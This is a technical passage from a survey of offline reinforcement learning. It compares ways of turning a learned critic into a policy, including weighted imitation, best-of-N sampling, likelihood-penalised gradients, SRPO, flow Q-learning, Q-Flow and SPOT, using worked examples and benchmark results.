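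As M grows, the weighted sample approaches the reverse-KL optimum, μ̂e^{Q/λ}/Z. The method uses the critic's values but not its gradients. It needs samples from the behaviour model but not likelihoods, so it suits diffusion and flow models. Siegel and colleagues adjust λ automatically to keep the average divergence from the prior below a limit. This method can compare many actions in the same state, whereas the weighted regression described earlier typically has only one logged action per state.

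Few of those actions may count, however. The effective sample size, $1/\sum_j w_j^2$, is M when the weights are equal and 1 when a single action has all the weight. Suppose 20 draws include one action valued at 3 and nineteen valued at 0:

| λ | Weight on the best action | Effective samples out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 17.9 |
| 1 | 51% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 1.1 |

At λ = 0.5 the policy in effect copies one action, even if the critic's value of 3 is wrong. Drawing more actions helps only slowly. If their values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2λ, the effective share is about e⁻⁴, or 18 in every thousand draws.

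A better prior helps more. Siegel and colleagues' preferred prior imitates a logged action only if the rewards that followed, plus the estimated value of the state reached, at least equal the current policy's value. If this filtering raised the share of good actions in the example from one in twenty to one in two, λ = 0.5 would leave 10 effective samples. In their tests on a simulated hopping robot, where the data mixed conflicting ways of moving, only the filtered prior succeeded. On a real robot arm, the filtered method relearned seven block-handling tasks from logged data in under 12 hours, while the original training, slowed by running the robot, took over 200 hours. Siegel and colleagues also optimised the same constrained objective by reparameterisation, so the prior can be chosen separately from the gradient method.

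Weighting can also counteract the behaviour policy's bias towards common actions. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a method called InAC, which divides each logged action's weight by its behaviour density. This stops the optimum from favouring common actions and brings it closer to a true support constraint. But dividing by a density of 0.001 multiplies an action's weight by 1,000, so a few rare actions can dominate a batch. The method also depends, again, on an estimated density.

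### Picking the best of N samples

EMaQ's rule of taking the highest-valued of N sampled actions needs no separately trained policy:

$$\pi_N(s)=\arg\max_{a_j}\,Q(s,a_j),\qquad a_1,\dots,a_N\sim\hat\mu(\cdot\mid s).$$

BCQ, an earlier method by Fujimoto and colleagues, also uses a trained network to adjust each candidate slightly before the comparison. The number of candidates, N, replaces the likelihood weight. The policy copies the behaviour model when N = 1, and a larger N gives the critic more influence.

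Only one of the N samples determines the action, so when Q is sharply peaked, the difficulty is finding the peak. If the good actions have a total probability of 1%, ten draws include one about 10% of the time, and a 95% chance takes about 300 draws. This gets much worse with more dimensions. If a robot has six joints and a good action requires each torque to fall in a range that independent draws hit one time in five, only one draw in 15,625 succeeds on average. Following the critic's gradient can move an action towards such a peak from a distance, provided that the slope leads there.

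A larger sample also includes more actions whose values the critic gets wrong. Suppose 99% of the behaviour model's actions have true values that are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the critic estimates these correctly. The other 1% have a true value of 0, but the critic estimates it as 5.

| N | Chance of drawing an overvalued action | Critic's average estimate for the chosen action | True average value |
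|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.87 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 26% | 2.81 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.09 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The true value peaks at around N = 30 and then falls, while the critic's estimate keeps rising. Someone who has only logged data can see the estimate but not the true value, and would choose too large an N. A limit on KL divergence from the behaviour model does little to reveal the problem, because the divergence grows slowly with N. If no two actions have exactly the same Q-value, it is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

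In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of turning the same learned values into a policy: weighted imitation of logged actions, a gradient through the critic with a behaviour cloning term, and the best of N samples. They tuned each method separately for each task. The gradient method matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. On one running-robot dataset, with values from implicit Q-learning, the gradient method scored 101, best-of-N 77 and weighted imitation 71. On a large ant maze, best-of-N scored 24, the gradient method 17 and weighted imitation 12. These results favour using the critic's gradient in most of the tasks, but they don't test the likelihood term, because the gradient method relied on cloning to stay near the data.

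## What does a gradient update do to the policy?

In the comparison that closed the previous section, following the critic's gradient was usually the best way to turn learned values into a policy. When the objective also contains the likelihood term, each update combines two slopes. For a policy that gives one action per state, the chain rule yields

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial\pi_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\top}\big(\nabla_a Q_\phi(s,a)+\lambda\,\nabla_a\log\hat\mu(a\mid s)\big)\Big],\qquad a=\pi_\theta(s).$$

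The first slope, ∇ₐQ, gives the direction in which a small change of action raises the critic's estimate fastest. The second slope, the score, is weighted by λ and points towards actions more typical of the data. Their weighted sum is the direction in which to move the action. The remaining factor, ∂π/∂θ, describes how each parameter affects the action, so it converts the desired change of action into a change of parameters.

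That last factor can block a change that both slopes point towards. Many policy networks pass their output *u* through the tanh function to keep actions between −1 and 1. At *u* = 4 the slope of tanh is only 0.0013, so if an error in the critic's slope has pushed an action to the limit, the action barely moves back when the critic improves. In their 2024 comparison, Park and colleagues instead clipped actions to the permitted range before passing them to the critic. They found that this worked better than tanh throughout and was important for good results in some environments.

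### Where the two slopes balance

The action stops moving where the two slopes cancel. If the logged actions follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation σ, the score is −(a − m)/σ². With a constant critic slope *g*, the balance point is

$$a^*=m+\frac{\sigma^2 g}{\lambda}.$$

In the steering example, half the logged commands centre on −1 and half on +1, each with standard deviation 0.2, and a command of 0 hits the obstacle. Near +1 the score is −25(a − 1). With λ = 0.5, the action settles at 1.16 if the critic's slope is 2, which is within one standard deviation of +1. If the critic's slope is erroneously 20, the action settles at 2.6, eight standard deviations from +1, where the log-density is about −32.

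The displacement is proportional to the slope, so the likelihood term reduces the effect of a critic error but doesn't limit it. Raising λ to 5 would bring the action back to 1.16 under the erroneous slope, but a correct slope of 2 would then move the action by only 0.016. A constant slope is a severe test, since a real critic's estimate may peak and fall again. If the estimate peaked at 1.5, the action would stop before that point.

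When actions have several dimensions, the score pulls hardest in the directions where the logged actions vary least. If a robot arm's logged wrist angles vary little and its elbow angles vary widely, the policy can therefore change the elbow much more than the wrist. A squared-distance cloning penalty pulls equally hard in every direction.

Between the two groups of steering commands, the score is 25(tanh(25a) − a). It is zero at a = 0, the least likely command between the groups, so likelihood alone gives no direction there. This balance is unstable because at a = 0.01 the score is already 5.9, which pushes the action to the right. With a critic slope of 2, an action that starts above about −0.007 moves to the right-hand group, and one that starts below it moves to the left-hand group. A small critic error early in training can therefore determine which group the policy moves towards.

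The policy may then be unable to leave the group of actions it is in. With a slope of 2, an action in the left-hand group settles at −0.84, even though the objective is 4 higher at 1.16. The critic's slope must exceed about 11 to move the action across the gap, but a constant slope that large would also push it past the right-hand group to about 1.9, more than four standard deviations from that group's centre. Taking the best of N samples avoids this problem because the samples come from both groups.

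### Why Q is rescaled

Changing the units of reward changes the critic's slope but not the score. In the steering example, counting rewards in cents instead of dollars would move the balance point from 1.16 to 17. SPOT guards against this by dividing Q by its average absolute value, as described earlier. This division comes from *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced TD3+BC. The trade-off still has to be chosen separately, and *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that TD3+BC still multiplies the rescaled value term by a fixed constant.

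Dividing by the average absolute Q-value is also an indirect correction, because the update depends on slopes. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises every Q-value by 100 but doesn't change the slopes or the best policy. If the average absolute Q-value was 10, it becomes 110, and the critic's influence on the policy falls to one eleventh of what it was. Researchers often apply such offsets. Park and colleagues, for instance, subtract 1 from every reward in the ant mazes, following earlier work.

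Chen and colleagues multiplied λ by the length of ∇ₐQ in their ant-maze experiments, where implicit Q-learning sometimes produced wildly divergent values. This has the same effect on the balance point as dividing the critic's slope by its own length. In the steering example with λ = 0.5, slopes of 2 and 20 would both settle the action at 1.08. The rescaling limits the harm from an exaggerated slope, but it discards information about how much the choice of action matters. In a state where all actions are nearly equal in value, a slope of 0.001 that is mostly noise moves the action just as far.

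On the walking tasks, Chen and colleagues used a fixed weight λ with no rescaling. The best value ranged from 2 to 100 across nine datasets, and they suspect it depends on both the behaviour distribution and the spread of the Q-values.

### Overshooting and shared parameters

A gradient gives the right direction only for a small step. Suppose each update moves the steering command by η times the combined slope. Near the right-hand group, with λ = 0.5, the update multiplies the distance from the balance point by 1 − 12.5η. A step size of η = 0.04 halves the distance. Between 0.08 and 0.16, the command overshoots the balance point but still settles there. Above 0.16, each overshoot is larger than the last.

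With η = 0.2 and a critic slope of 2, an action that starts at 1.00 moves to 1.40, 0.80, 1.70, 0.35 and 2.38, and then to −0.66, which is in the left-hand group. The swings grow because the step size exceeds the largest stable value, 2σ²/λ, which is 0.16 here. Less variation within each group or a larger likelihood weight λ lowers this limit. If the standard deviation of each group were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the limit would fall to 0.0016. Increasing λ to reduce the influence of a bad critic can therefore make training unstable unless the step size is also reduced.

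Chen and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. This keeps a steep slope from producing a very large step, but the action still moves toward the same balance point.

A real update changes parameters that affect the actions in many states. To first order, an update made for state *s* changes the action in another state *s′* by

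$$\Delta\pi_\theta(s')\approx\eta\,\frac{\partial\pi_\theta(s')}{\partial\theta}\Big(\frac{\partial\pi_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\top}\big(\nabla_aQ_\phi(s,a)+\lambda\nabla_a\log\hat\mu(a\mid s)\big).$$

The effect is large when the same parameters control both actions. In an extreme case, one parameter sets the action in two states, and the logged actions in both have mean +1 and standard deviation 0.2. The critic has a false slope of 20 in the first state and a correct slope of 0 in the second. With λ = 0.5, the actions would settle at 2.6 and 1.0 if they had separate parameters, but both settle at 1.8 with the shared one. Sharing halves the first action's distance from the data mean but moves the second action four standard deviations away from it, even though the critic's slope there is correct.

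Large networks have enough parameters to treat different states more independently, but an update on one state still changes the policy in nearby states. This is useful when similar actions are good in those states. It also means that training can stop when the slopes cancel on average over the log, even if they don't cancel in every state.

### SRPO: taking the score from a diffusion model

The update uses the slope of log μ̂, not its value. A diffusion model provides this slope even though it has no usable formula for the likelihood. Chen and colleagues used this property in 2023 in score regularized policy optimization (SRPO).

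The model's network $\hat\varepsilon$ learns to predict the noise ε in a noisy version of a logged action, $a_t=\alpha_t a+\sigma_t\varepsilon$. The best prediction is −σₜ times the score of the noisy action distribution. Dividing the network's output by −σₜ therefore gives this score with one network evaluation, without running the whole denoising process. At very low noise, the result is nearly the score of the logged actions.

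SRPO trains a critic by implicit Q-learning and a diffusion behaviour model separately, then holds both fixed while it trains a small policy network with one action per state. The combined slope is

$$\nabla_aQ_\phi(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\big[\omega(t)\,(\hat\varepsilon(a_t,s,t)-\varepsilon)\big],\qquad a=\pi_\theta(s).$$

Unlike the basic update, this one averages over noise levels, with weights ω(t), and subtracts the noise ε. Chen and colleagues took both ideas from DreamFusion, which uses an image model to create three-dimensional objects.

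These methods average over noise levels because the score of a complicated distribution can trap the policy at a local peak, and noise smooths the distribution. In the steering example, the critic slope needed to cross between the groups falls from 11 to about 0.8 when the data is blurred with noise of standard deviation 0.5. But the blurred score also pulls less strongly towards the data. If it were used on its own with λ = 0.5 and a critic slope of 2, the action would settle at 2.16, compared with 1.16 for the unblurred score.

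Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They prove that adding the same noise to the policy and the behaviour distribution doesn't change which policy minimises the divergence alone, but does change the best policy once the critic's term is included. At the highest noise levels, the score describes little except the noise. In their tests, ant-maze results were sensitive to the weighting of noise levels, while walking results were not. They chose ω(t) = σₜ², which gives low noise levels little weight.

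Subtracting ε, which averages to zero, serves as a baseline that leaves the average update unchanged. It reduces variance when the network's prediction closely follows the added noise. For an action at the centre of a group with standard deviation 0.2, the baseline reduces the standard deviation of one sample from 0.93 to 0.07 when σₜ = 0.6. When σₜ = 0.1, the baseline raises that standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.80, but SRPO gives this noise level only a thirty-sixth of the weight it gives σₜ = 0.6. Chen and colleagues found that the baseline improved performance slightly but consistently.

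The first tests of SRPO used complicated two-dimensional distributions of actions. Each test had one target point, chosen from a grid, and an action's value was minus its squared distance from that point. With a small likelihood weight, the policy's actions landed near the target. As the weight increased, the actions moved to the data. These tests have a single state and a value function that is correct by construction, so they mainly show that the diffusion model's score can keep a policy near an irregular distribution.

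SRPO averaged 87.1 on the D4RL walking datasets, compared with 88.0 for Diffusion-QL, which uses a diffusion model as its policy. IDQL is the most informative comparison because it shares SRPO's critic training and behaviour model but picks the best of many sampled actions. SRPO scored higher than IDQL on the walking tasks (87.1 against 82.1) and lower on the ant mazes (73.6 against 79.1). It also produced actions 25 to 1,000 times faster than the diffusion-based methods it was compared with, using at most 0.25% of their computation per action.

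Park, Li and Levine (2025) later tested SRPO on harder tasks in *Flow Q-Learning*. Its success rate averaged 14% across ten groups of OGBench tasks, compared with 23% for IDQL. Park et al. consider implicit Q-learning less effective than actor-critic training, but SRPO and IDQL both use it, so it can't explain the gap between them. Local peaks may be part of the reason, though the experiments did not test this.

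### Why following the critic often beats weighted imitation

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park et al., 2024) gives the broadest comparison of extraction methods. Its main experiments consist of 15,488 training runs across eight environments. In each environment, Park and colleagues separately varied the amount of data used to train the value function and the amount used to train the policy.

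The gradient method matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. The exception was a robot-arm task controlled from images, where it scored 20 and weighted imitation 23. Its largest lead was 193 to 94, on a walking robot whose data came from programs trained to explore without regard to the task. Training the value function on more data often did little to improve weighted imitation, which suggests that weighted imitation was failing to use what the value function had learned.

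Park and colleagues offer three explanations. Weighted imitation averages logged actions, so its actions stay within the log's range, whereas a critic's gradient can move the policy to a better action outside it. Weighted imitation also relies on few samples, because one transition with a weight of e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 with a weight of e². With only 100,000 transitions, strongly weighted imitation fitted its training data much better than held-out data. Finally, every weight is positive, so the method raises the probability of bad logged actions as well as good ones. If each state occurs only once in the log, a flexible network can memorise every action, which reduces the method to ordinary imitation.

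The first explanation also implies a risk, because a policy that can leave the range of the data can also follow an incorrect critic gradient. This ability is most useful when the data are broad enough to make the critic reliable.

The study does not settle how well the likelihood term works, because its gradient method relied on the behaviour cloning term. Its policies were normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, so that term amounts to the squared-distance penalty that pulls the policy towards the obstacle in the steering example. Park and colleagues also tuned λ in the simulator for every combination of dataset sizes. They still recommend always using the gradient method instead of weighted imitation, although they only analyse continuous actions.

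### Differentiating through a many-step actor

A policy that can represent several groups of actions would avoid the averaging, and a flow model is one candidate. But a flow model produces its action in many steps. Starting from random noise $x_0=z$, it computes

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\frac{1}{M}\,v_\theta(s,k/M,x_k),\qquad k=0,\dots,M-1,$$

and takes $x_M$ as the action. To learn how a parameter affects the action, a program has to differentiate through every later step, a procedure known as backpropagation through time. The influence of an early step passes through the product of the later steps' derivatives,

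$$\frac{\partial x_M}{\partial x_k}=\prod_{j=k}^{M-1}\Big(I+\frac{1}{M}\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x_j}\Big),$$

with later factors on the left. If each of ten steps multiplies a small disturbance by 1.5, the total factor is about 58. If each halves it, the factor is about 0.001. The cost of the calculation also grows with the number of steps.

The steering example is an extreme case. An exact flow has to map negative noise to the left-hand group and positive noise to the right-hand group. Near the centre of either group, a small change in *z* changes the action by about a third as much. At *z* = 0, it changes the action by about 54,000 times as much. Few random draws land close enough to zero for this to matter, but those that do can dominate a batch's gradient. A trained network would be smoother than the exact flow, but any model that separates the groups well must be steep between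 them.

Taking one large step instead of many doesn't solve the problem. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the learned velocities usually trace curved paths, so a single step along the initial direction ends in the wrong place. In the steering data, the average direction at the start leads from any *z* to the mean of the data, so a single step always gives a command of 0 and the policy drives into the obstacle.

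### Flow Q-learning

An earlier section described the penalty in flow Q-learning (FQL), which keeps a one-step actor close to a flow model of the data. Park and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 to avoid differentiating through the flow's steps. The flow model only imitates the data, and only the actor learns from the critic. Each training round updates the critic, then the flow model, then the actor, whose loss is

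$$L_\pi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,z}\big[-Q_\phi(s,\pi_\theta(s,z))+\lambda\|\pi_\theta(s,z)-F(s,z)\|^2\big].$$

Here *F(s, z)* is the action the flow model generates from the same noise, normally in ten steps. The program treats it as a fixed target, so no gradient passes through the flow. The finished policy also doesn't have to solve the flow equation each time it acts, as *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

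The combined slope on the action is now ∇ₐQ − 2λ(a − F). Each noise value has its own target, so the penalty preserves the spread of the data instead of drawing every action to the most common one. But the strength of the penalty no longer depends on how widely the logged actions are spread, so a constant critic slope *g* shifts every action by g/(2λ). The one-step actor also has to represent the jump between separate groups of actions with a single smooth function, so some of its actions fall between the groups.

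Park and colleagues tested FQL on 73 tasks, 50 of which were OGBench tasks with states rather than images as input. FQL's success rate on those 50 averaged 43.8%. FBRAC, an otherwise identical version that differentiated through all the flow steps, averaged 28.6%. This comparison isolates the extraction method well because the researchers used the same code and network designs for both versions and tuned each one separately.

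A simple Gaussian policy sometimes did better than FQL. ReBRAC, Tarasov and colleagues' method with separate cloning penalties for the actor and critic, succeeded 26% of the time in the giant ant maze, compared with 9% for FQL. It also scored 59 on D4RL's hand-manipulation tasks, where FQL scored 52. FQL's advantage was clearest in object manipulation, where the logged actions fall into several distinct groups, but FQL's penalty weight still needed tuning for each environment.

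### Q-Flow

In Doo and colleagues' two-dimensional tests, described earlier, FBRAC was expressive but unstable, and FQL was more stable but less expressive. Their method, Q-Flow (2026), keeps the many-step actor but changes how it learns from the critic. It trains an additional network to estimate the value of a partly generated action.

A flow has no randomness after the initial noise, so each partly generated action leads to exactly one final action. The value of the partial action is therefore the critic's value for that final action:

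$$V(s,x_t,t)=Q\big(s,\Psi(s,x_t,t)\big),$$

where Ψ carries $x_t$ to the end of the flow. In training, the program picks a point on the straight line between random noise and a logged action. It runs the current policy forward from there, asks the critic for the value of the result, and trains V to predict that value. This requires solving the flow equation but not differentiating through it.

The policy then learns a velocity that combines imitation with the slope of V:

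$$v_{\text{target}}=(a-z)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_{x_t}V(s,x_t,t).$$

The first part is the ordinary flow-matching target, and the second shifts the path towards actions with higher Q-values. Each update involves only one point on the path, so the gradient no longer contains the long product of derivatives.

The three penalties have different effects when the logged actions vary little. The table assumes normally distributed logged actions with standard deviation σ, a constant critic slope *g*, and exact optimisation. The weights are set so that a slope of 2 shifts the action by 0.16 in every method when σ = 0.2.

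| Method | Average shift from the data | Shift when σ = 0.2 | Shift when σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | σ²g/λ | 0.8 standard deviations | 0.08 standard deviations |
| Q-Flow | about 1.57σg/λ | 0.8 standard deviations | 0.8 standard deviations |
| FQL | g/(2λ) | 0.8 standard deviations | 8 standard deviations |

In the narrow case, FQL with the same weight would move the policy completely outside the range of the data. With the likelihood term, the policy would barely move, which is safer if the narrow range reflects a real limit but needlessly restricts improvement if it only reflects habit. In all three methods, a critic slope that is ten times too steep still makes the shift ten times too large.

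Q-Flow averaged 54.4% on the same 50 OGBench tasks, about ten points above FQL. It succeeded 40% of the time in the giant ant maze, compared with 9% for FQL, and 49% of the time on one set of puzzles, compared with 30% for FQL. It was slightly behind FQL in a task where a four-legged robot moves a ball. Doo and colleagues took the other methods' scores from published results instead of rerunning them.

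Two ablations support the design. Keeping the value network V but differentiating through the flow steps gave worse results, so the extra network alone doesn't explain the gain. Applying the ordinary critic to partly generated actions worked on some tasks and failed on others, probably because the critic was trained only on finished actions. With 50 flow steps, Q-Flow trained about twice as fast as FBRAC.

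The method's main limitation, according to Doo and colleagues, is that V has to track a policy that keeps changing. V's targets come from the critic's value for the policy's final action, so any error in that value carries over to V. The trained policy, unlike FQL's, still needs many steps to produce an action.

Doo and colleagues ran a second comparison with harder manipulation tasks, larger groups of critics, more cautious value estimates and, in some tasks, policies that output several actions at once. The table gives average success rates for both comparisons. The task sets differ, so only scores within a column are comparable.

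| Method | How it uses the critic | Standard tasks | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAWAC | weighted imitation | 16.0% | – |
| FBRAC | gradient through all flow steps | 28.6% | 10.0% |
| IFQL | best of N samples | 30.2% | 33.6% |
| ReBRAC | gradient through a normal policy | 31.0% | 39.1% |
| FQL | gradient through a one-step actor | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Q-Flow | gradient at partly generated actions | 54.4% | 47.5% |

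These later tests support the 2024 study's finding that weighted imitation makes poor use of the critic, but they also show that a gradient passed through every flow step does no better than picking the best of N samples. The second comparison weakens the case for one-step flow actors, because FQL barely beat best-of-N and scored below ReBRAC. Q-Flow had the highest average score, but it succeeded 38% of the time on tasks with two cubes, compared with 65% for the best competing method, and never on the larger puzzles. None of the methods in the table uses the likelihood term.

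### States the log does not contain

Every update described so far starts from a logged state. The finished policy also meets states outside the log, where its actions depend entirely on shared parameters trained on the logged ones. Park and colleagues (2024) suggest that how well the policy generalises to these new states often limits performance.

Park and colleagues measured the squared distance between the policy's action and an expert's action in three sets of states: those used for training, held-out states from the same log, and those the policy reached when it ran. They then let policies trained offline continue learning online in six D4RL tasks. In many of the tasks, the distances on training and held-out states stayed flat while the distance on the states the policy reached fell. This last distance was also the best predictor of reward. They conclude that current methods may already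 learn good actions for familiar states, and that unfamiliar states cause much of the remaining shortfall in performance.

The measure has two acknowledged weaknesses. If a state has two very different good actions, a policy that picks the one the expert didn't will score poorly. Also, some of the experts were trained policies that only approximated the best behaviour.

The first remedy is to collect broader data. In tests on logs from expert policies with different amounts of added noise, the noisier logs generally led to better policies, even though the individual actions were worse. The noise took the robot into more states, so fewer were unfamiliar later.

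The other remedies adjust the policy after deployment. One takes an extra step along the critic's slope before each action,

$$a\leftarrow a+\beta\,\nabla_aQ_\phi(s,a),$$

and the other continues to train the policy on the states it visits, with a penalty for departing from the original policy. Both improved on weighted imitation in many of eight simulated tasks, often by a wide margin. The first method uses the critic's slope with no score to balance it, in states where the critic may be least reliable. With β = 0.05, a false slope of 20 would move the action by a full unit, or five standard deviations in the steering example.

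The likelihood term might not protect the policy in a state outside the logs. Its training updates average over logged states only, so they never directly correct the policy's action in that state. A program could still compute the likelihood score before acting, but the behaviour model would also be extrapolating, and its estimate of which actions are typical might be wrong.

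## How well does the likelihood term keep actions within the data, and at what cost?

The likelihood term acts directly only in logged states, and even there it sets no minimum on an action's density, so a policy can still choose a very unlikely action if the critic assigns it a high enough Q-value. The 2022 paper that introduced SPOT has some of the most direct experiments on how often this happens.

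### Density and return in SPOT's tests

Wu and colleagues trained SPOT with likelihood weights (λ) of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, then estimated the behaviour density of each policy's actions across the logged states. On halfcheetah-medium, policies trained with larger weights kept to high-density actions, and low-density actions became much more common as the weight decreased.

They then tested whether SPOT gives up less reward than other methods when they stay equally close to the data. On the three medium-replay datasets, they compared it with behaviour cloning, TD3+BC, BCQ, PLAS (whose policy can choose only among actions that a VAE's decoder produces) and BEAR, the sample-distance method of Kumar and colleagues. They varied the strength of each method's constraint and plotted return against the 5th percentile of the log-densities of the policy's actions, which 95% of the actions exceed.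 No other method earned a higher return than SPOT at the same percentile. BEAR had both low returns and a low 5th percentile.

These densities are VAE estimates of the kind that SPOT's training raises, which favours SPOT in the comparison. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* gives a reason to be cautious about such estimates. It compares a VAE with a Gaussian as the behaviour model for its method, ACPO. When the researchers added random noise to logged actions, the VAE did not consistently give the noisy actions a low enough likelihood. Policies that relied on the VAE also did clearly worse on two of the nine walking datasets. SPOT uses a different VAE, but the SPOT plots could not show whether it has the same fault.

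### The benchmark scores

The table adds up the scores that Wu and colleagues report. SPOT's are averages over ten seeds.

| Datasets | SPOT | Implicit Q-learning | CQL | TD3+BC | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (3) | 230.8 | 191.9 | 175.0 | 191.3 | 170.8 |
| Medium-replay (3) | 244.0 | 212.7 | 217.7 | 187.3 | 80.7 |
| Medium-expert (3) | 298.2 | 287.8 | 305.8 | 298.8 | 215.2 |
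| All walking (9) | 773.0 | 692.4 | 698.5 | 677.4 | 466.7 |
| Ant mazes (6) | 359.6 | 392.4 | 218.0 | 120.2 | 91.6 |

SPOT's lead on the walking tasks comes entirely from the medium and medium-replay data. When half the data came from an expert, SPOT did no better than TD3+BC and slightly worse than CQL.

TD3+BC is the most useful comparison because it has the same base algorithm and differs mainly in its penalty, a squared distance from the logged action. On the four medium and large mazes, TD3+BC scored 0.2 in total and SPOT scored 225.4. Implicit Q-learning still did better than SPOT on the mazes as a whole, although 24.9 of its 32.8-point lead came from a single dataset for the smallest maze. (The maze totals differ from those in the first section because Wu and colleagues reran the methods on a corrected version of the data.)

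In another test, the policies kept learning online in the mazes for a million steps. SPOT's total rose from 367.8 to 569.0, out of a possible 600 or so, while implicit Q-learning's rose from 378.6 to 490.4. During this phase, λ fell steadily to a fifth of its initial value and the VAE stayed fixed. TD3, the base algorithm, failed when it had to learn the mazes online from scratch, so the offline training clearly helped. SPOT's gain does not show how much the penalty had reduced reward, because the policy also received new data as λ fell.

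Later methods have overtaken these scores. ACPO totals 802.7 on the walking datasets and 432.0 on the mazes, and BDPO, the diffusion method described earlier, totals 852.1 and 502.0. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report an average of 90 on the six mazes, compared with 59.9 for SPOT. Their policy generates several actions per state. The penalty draws each action towards the logged one and pushes the generated actions apart, most strongly away from those the critic rates poorly. On the 50 standard OGBench tasks, the method succeeds about 66% of the time, compared with 54% for Q-Flow. That comparison does not include SPOT.

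SPOT's weakest results appear in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization*, which reports a score of 0.0 for SPOT on two kitchen datasets where implicit Q-learning totals 98.9. TD3+BC scores only 0.8 on the same datasets, so SPOT's low score may be partly due to the base algorithm the two methods share.

### What an average penalty leaves open

SPOT's derivation began with a minimum density in every state and ended with an average over states. In the earlier steering example with λ = 0.5, following a correct critic slope of 2 lowers the action's log-density by 0.32, while following an incorrect slope of 20 lowers it by 32.

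Suppose the false slope occurs in one state out of a hundred. The average log-density then falls to 0.64 below the peak, and that state accounts for half of the drop. The average looks harmless because it would be the same if the action in every state were about 1.1 standard deviations from the centre.

The 5th percentile of action likelihood can miss actions far outside the data. If 96% of a policy's actions sit at the centre of the data and 4% lie eight standard deviations away, the 5th percentile is the same as for a policy that always takes the central action. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, that 4% is about 40 actions that the behaviour policy would almost never take, and in a walking task one of them may be enough to make the robot fall.

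Raising λ for every state would limit the effect of the false slope, but it would also limit improvement where the critic is right. A weight that varies by state avoids this trade-off in principle. Selective state-adaptive regularisation, a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues, adjusts its cloning penalty to the quality of the data in each state. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method averaged 89.1 on the walking datasets, compared with 75.3 for TD3+BC. According to the same paper, training took about 25 hours on one Hopper dataset, compared with 2.4 for TD3+BC. The two methods differ in more than the weighting, so the scores do not isolate its effect.

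### How an unlikely action feeds back through the critic

SPOT applies the likelihood term only to the actor, so the critic's targets contain the full estimated value of the policy's next action, however unlikely that action is. Suppose this value is 5 too high in one state, and γ = 0.99. If the policy follows a logged route to that state, the estimated values 50 steps earlier are still about 3 too high.

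The policy may then choose common actions to reach the misjudged state. The likelihood term does little to discourage this because it compares actions within a single state, where the action that leads towards the misjudged state may be as common as the alternatives. Meanwhile, the actor keeps moving towards whatever the critic overrates in the misjudged state, and the next targets use the critic's value for the new action. TD3 adds noise to target actions and uses the lower of two value estimates, which reduces this feedback but does not remove it.

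*Proximal Action Replacement* presents a theorem suggesting that such a departure from the data would show up as a high training loss. In the notation used here, it states that

$$\min_Q L_Q\ \ge\ \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\pi(s')-\mu(s')\|^2\big],$$

where μ(s′) is the behaviour policy's action in the next state. The factor κ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the critic's slopes, which measures how much the slopes vary in the direction where they vary least.

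The proof starts from the correct premise that the variance of the targets sets a minimum for the loss, because no single estimate can match different targets for the same state and action. But if the state and action fully determine the reward and the next state, and the policy is deterministic, there is only one target, so the minimum loss is zero however far the policy strays from the data. For example, the policy for the robot arm in the first section flings the cube, an action absent from the log, and the critic's loss is still zero.

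The bound can fail even in a random environment. Suppose a logged action leads with equal probability to one of two next states that have the same value under the behaviour policy, with γ = 0.9. If the new policy's action raises the estimated value by 1 in one state and lowers it by 1 in the other, the variance of the target is 0.81. If it raises the estimate by 1 in both states, the variance is zero, although both targets may be 0.9 too high. The proof also omits a covariance term that can cancel some of the variance.

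When an offline policy's actions diverge from the data, this may or may not raise the critic's loss, so a low loss is not evidence that the actions are well supported.

### The cost when the critic is right

The same paper's main criticism of behaviour penalties is that they can move the optimum away from the best action. As described earlier, it proves that this happens for squared-distance cloning with a finite weight on Q unless the logged actions are already optimal. The likelihood term has the same weakness, and a problem with one decision shows how large the loss is.

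Let the critic be exact, with Q(a) = −‖a‖², so the best of the two-dimensional actions is (0, 0). Let the logged actions follow a normal distribution centred on (2, 2), with variance 0.5 in each coordinate. Apart from a constant, the penalised objective is

$$J(a)=-\|a\|^2-\lambda\,\|a-(2,2)\|^2.$$

Its slope in each coordinate is −2aᵢ − 2λ(aᵢ − 2), which equals zero at

$$a_i=\frac{2\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

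| λ | Action chosen | Q-value | Log-density relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | −8.0 |
| 0.1 | (0.18, 0.18) | −0.07 | −6.6 |
| 0.5 | (0.67, 0.67) | −0.89 | −3.6 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | −2.00 | −2.0 |
| 5 | (1.67, 1.67) | −5.56 | −0.2 |

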